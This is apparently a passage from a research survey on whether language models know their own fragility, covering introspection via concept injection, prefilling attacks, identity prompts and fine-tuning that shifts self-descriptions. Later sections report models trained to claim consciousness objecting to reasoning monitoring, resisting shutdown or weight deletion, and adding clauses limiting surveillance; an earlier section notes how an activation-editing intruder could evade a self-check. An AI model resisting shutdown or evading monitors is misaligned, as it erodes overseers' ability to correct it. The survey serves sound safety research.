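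Hathidara trained the agent on live household tasks, with several attempts at each, to find out what this information was. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in the agent's success rate. From its first step, the agent could recognise which tasks it would tend to fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A company could use the first ability to decide which repairs to give the agent, but an agent in the middle of a repair needs the second to know whether its attempt has gone wrong before it runs the next command.

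### Forecasting the effect of misleading input

An agent may also fail because someone misleads it, and this has received much less attention. Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict when a hint or the question "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. After training, Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5 percent, so Llama's forecasts were useful but no better than another model's.

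Related work studies how models respond when their context contradicts a fact they learned in training, for instance by saying that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers computed from a model's activations how much weight it gave each answer, and found that models could predict the resulting labels from examples. They took this as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the network's representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The classifier predicted how much weight the model gave the true answer with 50 percent accuracy for a Llama model and 57 percent for a Gemma model, compared with 46 and 48 percent for the models' own predictions. Some facts are easier to override than others, and the classifier could learn which ones from the words alone.

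In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their final answer. Current models can predict this to some extent but make systematic mistakes even on simple cases. Training improved the overall scores of models from three families, though the gains did not consistently seem to come from privileged access to information about themselves.

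None of these studies covers deliberate attacks. There seems to be no published experiment that asks an agent how likely it is to obey an instruction planted in a log file, or to let a user talk it out of its safety rules, and then checks the estimate by carrying out the attack. Such a forecast would be at least as useful as an estimate of coding ability for the agent repairing the booking server, because that agent reads whatever customers type into the booking form.

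## Whether models can detect changes to their own internal states

Some disturbances change a model's computation directly, rather than reaching the model through its input as an instruction planted in a log file does. A memory fault can corrupt the weights or activations, and anyone with access to the machine can edit them on purpose. A model that notices such a change has information about one way it can be damaged. The robot arm with the bent part had this kind of information, because its camera's images no longer matched its body model's predictions.

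To test whether language models have anything similar, researchers alter a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. They know what they changed and when, so they can check its answers. The activations are inside the network, unlike the sampling temperature, so the model could in principle detect the change.

### How concept injection works

The standard method is concept injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) applied it to the Claude models made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer. The first step is to find the activation pattern for a known concept. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations at one layer just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of its activations for the same request about other words. The resulting list of numbers, or vector, represents what is particular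 to bread. He made vectors for 50 randomly selected words this way.

The second step is to add the vector to the activations while the model is working on something unrelated:

h ← h + α × v

Here h is the list of activations that one layer passes to the next, v is the concept's vector, and α is the injection strength. Suppose a layer had only three activations, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector for bread was (0.3, 0.6, −0.2). An injection of strength 2 would change the activations to (2.6, 0.2, 0.1), and every later layer would work with the altered numbers. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer.

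Researchers have to find the right layer and strength by trial. In Claude Opus 4.1, injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. The model usually didn't report weaker injections. With stronger ones, the injected concept dominated the answer. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At the highest strengths, the output was often garbled.

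The model also needs instructions on what to look for, so the researchers explain in the prompt that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the answer. Control trials use the same prompt without an injection.

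Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong, as any reader could. In one failed trial, the model denied an injection, wrote that word, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer.

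### What the Claude models detected

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Opus 4 performed similarly, and the other Claude models did worse. None of the released models claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials. According to VentureBeat, Lindsey said the experiments were "on hard mode" because the models had not been trained on the task and had to do all the introspection in a single pass through the network.

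Most trials failed. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had plainly affected the output, but the model's report was wrong. Even successful answers contain much that nobody can check, such as claims that the thought feels intrusive or too intense. The experiment verifies only that the model detected an injection and named the concept.

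A model could also mistake an injected concept for a word in its prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models got both right at rates well above chance, so an injection can affect a model's report without overwriting its input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts this test to models that process images. The model has to name the main object in a picture, report whether it detects an injection and name the injected concept. Scoring these answers separately distinguishes a model that misses the injected concept "airplane" from one that mistakes it for something in the picture.

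### Words the model did not choose

Some software lets a user write part of Claude's answer, a technique called prefilling. Attackers use it to make a model appear to have already agreed to a request it would normally refuse. A model that could tell its own words from planted ones would have some protection against this.

Lindsey gave models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as their answer. In the next turn, he asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually replied that it was an accident. They could have based this reply on the text of the conversation, where "bread" was an unlikely answer, or on the activations computed before the answer, which carry information about what the model was going to say.

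To tell these explanations apart, Lindsey repeated the trials and injected the concept "bread" into the activations for the original sentence, before the planted answer. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own much more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Neither injecting a different word nor injecting "bread" only after the planted answer had this effect. The visible text was the same throughout, so the model must have used its earlier activations.

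This is good evidence that models use information about their own processing for a practical purpose, even when the prompt doesn't explain the experiment. But an intruder who can edit the activations that reveal a planted word could get past such a check by planting the word and the apparent intention together. The most effective layer was a little over halfway through the network, which differs from the layer in the detection experiment, so a model that can do one of these tasks may not have a general ability to monitor itself.

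### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lindsey's 20 percent counts only answers in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at several layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 injections in Qwen and 26,272 in Llama.

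Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 53.9 percent of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 31.7 percent. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of cases and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. In Qwen, detection was highest at one of the earlier layers and naming at a much later one. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so a true false-alarm rate of 9 percent for Qwen or 5 percent for Llama could still have produced no false alarms.

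When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen says "apple" with 97 percent probability. Excluding "apple", the wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. The wrong guesses look more like defaults than signs of partial knowledge, since a model that partly knew the concept would probably make related mistakes, such as "ocean" for "river".

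Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change the model's ability to detect an injection or to name the injected concept without changing the other. In the original prompt, the model appears to acknowledge the explanation with "Ok." They replaced this with the name of the concept they were about to inject. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while the largest improvement in detection at any layer was 11.4 points. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at the later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.

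The timing of the answers fits this pattern. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones appeared later, after about 15 words when the concept was injected at the earliest layer tested in this experiment and 43 when it was injected at the latest. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, but names the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes it towards that word. Injecting "bread" makes any model more likely to write "bread", even if the model can't detect anything about its internal state.

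Detecting that something is wrong, without identifying what, would still be useful to the repair agent, which could stop and ask someone to check the machine. But after reporting that something was wrong, Qwen often gave a specific and false account of what had happened. An engineer who acted on that account would look for the fault in the wrong place.

### How the network produces the report

Behavioural tests can't show which computations produce the answer "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), co-authored by Lindsey, traced them in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The researchers split the computation in individual layers into features, components that respond to particular patterns and push the output in particular directions.

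The paper identifies two groups of features that matter for detection, called gates and evidence carriers. The gates are active by default and favour the answer "no". The evidence carriers sit in earlier layers, just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different ones respond to different injected vectors. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to report an injection.

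The researchers tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they reset the strongest gates during an injection to the values they have without one, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They also gave the gates the values they take during an injection without injecting a concept, and the model claimed to detect an injected thought in up to 25.1 percent of these trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with a claim of detection, it named 46.2 percent of the concepts with the gates reset, compared with 57.7 percent without the reset. Noticing and naming therefore depend on largely different parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from the answers.

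Training seems to create the ability to detect injections. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish intermediate versions, real detection first appeared after a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The topic of these pairs made little difference, and none of the topics the researchers removed was essential.

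Training can also hide the ability, because assistants learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect without changing the model. On trials where the models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times more than in control trials, but later layers suppressed this signal, so the answers did not reflect it.

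Training can make models better at reporting changes to their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model to detect when a concept had been injected into its internal states. On concepts it had not met in training, the model detected up to 95.5 percent of injections and named 71.2 percent of the concepts, with no false alarms. The fine-tuning also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The result shows that a network can carry enough information to report most injections. It is weaker evidence about models without this training, because the fine-tuning may have built a detector for this one task.

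### Interference or just something odd

On every trial in Lindsey's experiment, either the researcher injected a concept or nothing unusual happened. The statements "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are therefore true on exactly the same trials. A model that could recognise only that something was unusual would get the same score as one that could recognise that its activations had been altered. Singh and colleagues raise this as their main objection, and they designed an experiment to separate the two abilities.

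The experiment also included a third kind of trial, called gaslighting. Nothing is injected into the model's activations, but the prompt begins with statements that the model is obsessed with, say, sushi and must relate everything to it. A model that can detect interference with its activations should not report an injection on these trials.

When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair share of the injections and rarely reporting one on control trials. But they also often classified the odd prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B did worse, reporting an injection on 10.9 percent of the real injection trials and 48.5 percent of the trials with odd prompts, though never on the control trials.

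The models might have done this only because they had no better answer available. Singh and colleagues therefore told them about all three possibilities and let them choose. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
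| Added an odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the researchers injected a concept, the model answered "injection" and "manipulated prompt" about equally often. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, an answer of "injection" is right 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. An answer of "manipulated prompt" is right only 32 percent of the time, and the model gave it more often after an injection than after a manipulated prompt. With the other version of the prompt, the model performed near chance overall.

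There are some reasons for caution about these results. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, whose activations are not available outside Anthropic. In Llama, the injection that gave the most accurate answers was at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's worked best two thirds of the way through the model. An injection so close to the input may affect later layers much as an odd input would. But Singh and colleagues also tried much later layers, which gave less accurate answers. Their detection rate for Gemma is far below the 39 percent in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, so they may not have found the injections that Gemma detects best. But missing those injections would not explain why Gemma reported injections on nearly half the trials with odd prompts.

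Singh and colleagues also question whether accurate detection would be enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. If injections make them larger, the report will be accurate and will depend causally on the program's internal state, but the program only links a number to a sentence. Singh and colleagues require a representation that is about the model's own processing. One sign of this would be the model using it for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence. They acknowledge that even a model that passed their three-choice test would not have met this requirement.

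In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a classifier that saw only words such as "France" and "Rome" matched a model's predictions about itself. They ran a similar check on a 2025 experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models predicted labels computed from their own activations for sentences about moral and immoral acts. On one set of labels, the classifier again did at least as well as the model. Another set came from a direction in the activations chosen so that the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. The original success therefore didn't require privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept that this part of their criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, where the researcher changes the activations and leaves the text alone.

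### What the controls rule out

Lindsey tested the simplest alternative explanation, that injections make a model say "yes" to anything. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also told the model that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection, but its detection rate was still 18 percent.

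Lederman and Mahowald used harder controls, worded more like the original question. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as it did about itself, which suggests that this kind of question biases it toward "yes". False claims were still common at the layers where the two rates differed. With one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and in 16.3 percent of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate for real injections was higher at these layers, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but it probably inflates the 53.9 percent figure.

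Smaller models' reports of injected thoughts are less reliable. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and concluded that a general bias towards "yes" confounds the test in small models. One remedy is to ask a question that cannot be answered with "yes". *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives OLMo 3 32B a numbered list of sentences, alters the activations for one of them and asks the model for that sentence's number.

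A bias towards "yes" could also come from the injected vectors, if some of them point in a direction that favours "yes". If so, reversing a vector that triggers detection should stop it from doing so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this with the difference between two concepts in both directions, such as "bread" minus "justice" and "justice" minus "bread". Among pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected on their own, both directions triggered detection in 23.3 percent of cases. A single "yes" direction can't explain these cases, though it might still contribute to other detections.

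Injecting random vectors tests whether models detect any sufficiently large disturbance. Opus 4.1 detected none until the vectors were about as large as a concept vector injected at strength 8, and then it detected 9 in 100. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three smaller models could locate injections. With random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, the models found the right position in 0.84, 6.71 and 0 percent of trials, and they reported injections no more often than when nothing was injected. The study takes this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector.

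That conclusion is right about a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance, but a model may instead detect concepts that are out of place. An odd prompt about sushi and an injected vector for sushi both introduce a meaningful concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, so such a detector would respond to both and ignore random noise. This would fit the results with random vectors and those of Singh and colleagues. It is also compatible with the wrong guesses about apples, since a network can respond only to meaningful patterns and still be unable to name the one it received. Some of the evidence carriers in Gemma respond to interjections and other informal turns in text, so the detector may partly reuse features that the model needs for ordinary reading.

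Lindsey argues that injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" but has no obvious connection with "yes", so answering a yes-or-no question requires the additional step of registering something about its own state, even if only that it is unusual. He presents this as indirect evidence that the model represents its state, and says that he has not demonstrated such a representation. The circuit in Gemma provides the additional step, but Singh and colleagues could reply that features which suppress other features are no more about the model's own processing than their program with the threshold is.

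Some of this dispute matters less in practice, because even an alarm that responded to both a corrupted activation and a strange instruction in a log file would help the repair agent. But the agent would still need to know which had occurred, since it should ignore the file if the instruction is strange and restart on another machine if its computation is corrupted. If it couldn't tell them apart, it might discard a sound log and continue on faulty hardware.

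### Changing an internal state through feedback

A system that could adjust its own activations might correct a disturbance as well as report it. Lindsey found some evidence that models can control their activations. When he asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, their activations matched the vector for aquariums more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums. But the instruction named the concept, and reading a word activates its representation to some extent.

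*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue. In neurofeedback, people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to raise it without knowing what it measures. In the version for language models, the model has to write a fixed sentence 50 times and receives a score after each attempt. A simple classifier computes the score from the model's activations, for example as the probability that they belong to a positive sentence, so a probability of 0.62 gives a score of 62. In some sessions the researchers reward negativity instead, and the same activations score 38. In others, the scores are random.

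The model isn't told what the score measures, and the text never changes. If the model can control the relevant activations, they should become more positive when positivity raises the score and less positive when negativity raises it. In the main test on sentiment, they became more positive in all three conditions, including the one with random scores, so the trend came mainly from something other than control, perhaps the repetition itself.

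Aoki and colleagues compared the final results under opposite rewards for four models, three sets of sentences and five layers, using both the activations and the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, more than expected by chance. But the effects were small and concentrated in one set of sentences and one model, Qwen3-8B, which had 19 significant results out of 30. The larger Qwen3-32B had 6.

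This is weak evidence for control, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. The model has to infer an unnamed quantity from 50 scores while writing a sentence it can't change. A model with some control over its activations could still fail to work out what to do with them. The largest model in the experiment had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems.

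### From injected concepts to ordinary failures

These experiments prepare the model for one kind of interference, which happens on half the trials. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, the rate of "yes" answers rose from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 of 50 answers gave any sign that the model had detected the injected concept.

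False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when corruption is rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 sessions is corrupted, and that a model detects 20 percent of corrupted sessions and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal ones. In 100,000 sessions, it would raise about 20 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an operator would learn to ignore them. Lindsey's 100 control trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

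A model's ability to report damage also depends on the system that may be damaged. Opus 4.1 reported injected concepts within a limited range of strengths, and above that range the concept dominated its answers. A severely damaged model may therefore be less likely to report the damage than a slightly damaged one, so an operator can't assume that a model that reports no damage is working properly.

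Most ordinary failures don't involve abnormal activations. If compaction drops a warning about a missing backup, the model processes the shortened text normally, so a detector of unusual internal states would find nothing. Such a detector may also miss cases where the agent confidently misreads an error message, because its activations may be typical of how it reads such messages.

A model that reports an injection is describing a disturbance already under way, but modeling fragility also involves predicting the effects of events that haven't happened yet. An experimenter could test this by asking a model how strong an injection of "bread" would have to be to garble its answers, then increasing the strength until the answers are garbled. To pass, the model would have to predict its own breaking point more accurately than a general rule for all models does. A pass would apply only to injected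 vectors, so the repair agent would still need a separate forecast of how many log files it can read before it starts to lose track of them.

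## What happens when a model's description of itself is changed

A model's answers about itself may have no effect on what it does. An experimenter can test this by changing the model's description of itself, keeping the task the same and checking whether its choices change. Suppose two copies of the repair agent receive the same server and request. One copy has notes showing that it botched four of its last five database conversions, and the other has notes showing that it has never botched one. If both copies run the conversion without making a backup, the agent isn't using this part of its self-description, even if it can recite it accurately.

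If only the first copy makes a backup, something in the notes changed its behaviour, but it may not be their description of the agent. The first set of notes also suggests that conversions on this kind of database tend to go wrong, which would give even an agent that had never failed a reason for caution. In every experiment of this kind, it is difficult to change the self-description and nothing else.

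### Three ways to change a self-description

The easiest way to change a model's description of itself is with an instruction, such as a line in the system prompt that tells the model what it is. The experimenter can swap the line between runs without changing the weights. But the line is part of the model's input, so the model may treat it as a role to play or as a hint about which answers the experimenter wants.

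Fine-tuning puts the description into the model's weights, so it doesn't appear in the context window. However, training a model on a few hundred answers about itself can also change how confident or emotional its other answers are. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the fine-tuned model with both the original and a model that received the same amount of training on something else.

Editing the activations, as Li and colleagues did to test for authorship, changes neither the text nor the weights. But a direction or feature in the activations can represent several things at once. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) edited features related to deception and role-play in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model claimed to have experiences more often when these features were suppressed and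 less often when they were amplified (96 and 16 percent of responses, according to *The state of AI consciousness research*). Such features probably also affect many statements unrelated to experience, so the edit doesn't isolate the self-description. The experiment also measured only what the model claims, and testing whether its choices change too would require a separate task.

### Telling a model that it is another model

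Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used instructions to change which model a system identified itself as. In their main task, the model is given two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of very positive words, such as "peace", and very negative ones, such as "hate". It has to write one of the two names after each word. A model with no preference would favour its own name in about half of its answers.

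On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87 to 98 percent of answers. When the researchers used the API, the interface for programmers, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 51 to 53 percent. They suspected that GPT-4o didn't know its name through the API, which lacks the website's system prompt stating it. When asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both readily answered Claude 2.0.

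This gap in the models' self-knowledge made the experiment possible. The researchers added one line to the system prompt that identified the model either correctly or as its rival in the comparison. The table shows how often the model's answers favoured its true name.

| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
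| GPT-4o, GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference followed the identity the model was told it had. It failed to reverse in only one case, in which Gemini also did not fully adopt the new identity. Gemini matched words such as "I" and "mine" with Gemini's name 44 percent of the time, whereas a full switch would have brought this close to zero.

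To test whether the positive words came from what the models had read about famous products, Lehr and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invented model called Kingo, about which no training text existed. They found similar effects. Existing associations did matter in answers about people. Gemini favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman in about 95 percent of answers, whether the prompt said it was Gemini or ChatGPT.

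The assigned identity also affected advice. In one scenario, a hospital asks the model to rate the safety of a medical chatbot. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a GPT-powered chatbot an average rating of 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Across ratings of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the two models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Gemini was less consistent than GPT-4o, and in one case it rated a Claude-powered chatbot as safer even when told it was Gemini. Most of the differences were a fraction of a point, so they would change only close decisions.

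These ratings show that a self-description can affect choices it is irrelevant to, since a chatbot is equally safe whichever model reviews it. They also show that a false description can steer a model as strongly as a true one, so the fact that a self-description changes behaviour is not evidence that it is accurate. If a supplier replaces the repair agent's model but doesn't update the notes, the new model may act on a description of the old one.

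A system prompt that tells a model it is Gemini also contains the word "Gemini", so the word alone might cause the effect. A prompt that mentioned Gemini only as a product the user had bought would test this.

### Training a model to claim that it is conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings, while still calling itself an AI. They took no position on whether any model is conscious. They tested whether training the model to make this claim would affect 20 preferences absent from the training examples, using single questions and longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

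The largest shifts concerned self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of the model's reasoning. The fine-tuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original never did. Its responses about the deletion of its weights and changes to its persona were also more negative. It expressed a desire for more independence and a memory that lasts between conversations, objected to having its written reasoning monitored, and said that it deserved moral consideration. Its responses about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, and about having a physical body did not clearly change, so the training did not make the model object to everything done to it or ask for everything it was offered.

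Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions after fine-tuning, but less. The effect was strongest when the system prompt told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences then generally moved in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but much further. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which say they are uncertain whether they are conscious, had a similar pattern of preferences without any fine-tuning by the researchers. This comparison shows only a correlation, because Anthropic's training could have produced both the uncertainty and the preferences.

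People already give agents descriptions of this kind. Chua and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with the template for OpenClaw's character file, which contains the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

The 600 examples were about consciousness and feelings, so they probably didn't teach the model anything new about what could shut it down or how likely that is. They changed its stated attitude to these events. The theory of AIμ similarly separates an agent's knowledge of what will kill it from its attitude to death. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing a model's self-description can change what it says it wants, but it doesn't show that the model understands its own fragility any better or worse.

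There is less evidence about actions. In one test, a simulated user asked the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to contribute to a proposal for analysing the reasoning of language models for safety purposes. The model sometimes added clauses that limited this surveillance. Chua and colleagues don't count this as misaligned, because the user had asked for the model's own contribution and it did not hide what it was doing.

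The models acted on their new preferences only when the researchers explicitly invited them to. They kept helping with tasks they said conflicted with these preferences, and the researchers saw no sabotage. In one of ten prompt settings in a test for broader misalignment, the model sometimes talked about wanting unlimited autonomy, though it said it wanted this to keep assisting users. It also expressed more empathy towards people than before. Most of the tests recorded what the models said, so they can't show whether a repair agent with the same training would obstruct a restart. Scenarios in which an agent has tools and faces a threat to its operation are a more direct test of that.

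### Role-play

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned model may have learned to play the role of a conscious AI. The role-play instruction had similar effects, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a lasting change in how the model represents itself could produce the same preferences.

A model's internal activations could help test whether its changed self-description is role-play. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, asked several open models about their own consciousness and checked the answers with classifiers that read these activations. The classifiers try to detect which statements a model represents as true, regardless of what it writes. The models said that people are conscious but that they themselves are not, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were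 untruthful. An experimenter could apply the same method to a model trained to claim consciousness. If the classifier gave similar results for that claim and for the lines of a fictional character, this would support the role-play explanation, provided that the classifier could recognise such lines in other models.

Berg and colleagues' edit counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If claims of experience were just a performance, damping the features related to role-play should have made them rarer, but they became more common. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes another reading, in which the edit brings out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model picked up from human writers. On that reading, the original model denies being conscious because it was trained to, and the edited model's claims reflect only the human writing it learned from.

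For an operator, the main difference between an agent that plays a conscious AI and one that represents itself as conscious is the range of situations in which the behaviour appears. Either agent can delete a file as easily as the other. But a role may depend on cues, such as questions about feelings, that a request to repair a booking server may not contain.

### Associations with human life

People who write about being conscious also tend to value survival, privacy and independence, so a model trained to call itself conscious may express these preferences too. To test whether the model was just imitating a person, Chua and colleagues trained another version to claim to be a conscious human. It behaved somewhat differently from the version that claimed to be a conscious AI, so imitation of people doesn't fully explain the results. This control doesn't rule out associations with conscious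 machines, which are common in fiction.

A reader commenting on the *Consciousness Cluster* post suggested that fine-tuning might have added only the premise "I am conscious", and that the model's new preferences might have followed from views it already held. Many people think conscious beings deserve moral consideration, which would imply a right to life, privacy and autonomy. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking the original GPT-4.1 how people should treat a conscious AI. If its answers matched the fine-tuned model's preferences, that would support the explanation.

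In this account, the self-description still causes the effect, because the model applies a general view to itself based on what it takes itself to be. The same process could help a model respond to its own fragility. For example, a repair agent that holds the view that unreliable systems should make backups would start making them once it learned that it was unreliable.

### Unusual training data

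Training a model on many odd answers might weaken its earlier training, regardless of their content. To check for this, Chua and colleagues trained control models to describe themselves as a toaster or as not conscious. The model that claimed consciousness shifted broadly compared with these controls, so training a model to make strange statements about itself is not enough to produce the effect.

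Training of this kind can still have side effects. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, measured some of them in five small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning on 90 questions about topics such as fear of death, the wish to continue existing and having a will of one's own. For each question, the model wrote four answers, its original version scored them for human-likeness, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Afterwards, one of the models said yes when asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end. The trained models still said they were AI systems when asked if they were human.

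For comparison, the researchers trained a counterpart to each model with the rewards reversed, which made it colder and more machine-like. Both models in each pair therefore received similar amounts of training on the same questions. The human-like models scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower than their counterparts on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. On another test, where users often state an opinion along with their question, the human-like models answered correctly 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more often, although for some models this gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. They also gave an explicit answer more often.

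These effects are small, but they appeared on tests unrelated to the models' existence. The scoring favoured strong expression, so the training may have made the models readier to take a position on anything. If an experimenter trains a model to say that it fears deletion, and it then objects more firmly to being deleted, the experimenter can't be sure that the fear is the cause. Training also pushed the twins in opposite directions, so a difference between them doesn't show which one moved. Ishikawa and colleagues did not test how the models respond to shutdown, so their experiment is evidence about the side effects of such training and not about self-preservation.

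### Changing what counts as the end

Hao and Ho came closer to changing only a model's description of its own durability, which is very different from claims about consciousness and fear. They fine-tuned five open models on statements about what the model's "I" refers to and when it ends. One version of each model learned that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. Another learned that it was the running instance and would end with the current process, even if someone saved its context. The other versions identified with the model family, the goal or the preferences.

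The researchers trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues and used another model to check that none stated a preference, made a value judgement or mentioned consciousness. They then described a proposal to end one of the five things, said the work would continue just as well, and asked the model to approve or decline. The table shows how often the models declined, on average, calculated from the results for each model.

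| What the proposal ends | Untrained models | Version trained to identify with it | The other four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| The running instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| The model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| The goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| The preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report increases of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points over the untrained models, but their results for the individual models don't support this description. The figures roughly match a comparison with the other four trained versions, which is more informative because all the versions received the same kind and amount of training. In every row, the version that identified with the thing under threat declined more often than the other four did on average. But when the goal was under threat, the instance version declined in 85 percent of cases and the preference version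 in 76 percent, both more often than the goal version. Training did not always increase resistance. The goal version declined as often as the untrained models, and the preference version slightly less often. The untrained figures are less certain because one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, usually refused to answer these questions before training.

A second scenario is better evidence that the models used what they had learned about their durability. The operator proposes to shut down the current deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to another system. The version that identified with its weights approved in 74 percent of cases when the replacement was an identical copy, and in 18 percent when it was an unrelated model. The version that identified with the running instance approved in only 11 and 5 percent, respectively, which makes sense because its process ends either way.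 The untrained models approved in 47 and 58 percent. The current deployment is lost in both cases, so the trained versions' answers depended on whether what they identified with would survive elsewhere.

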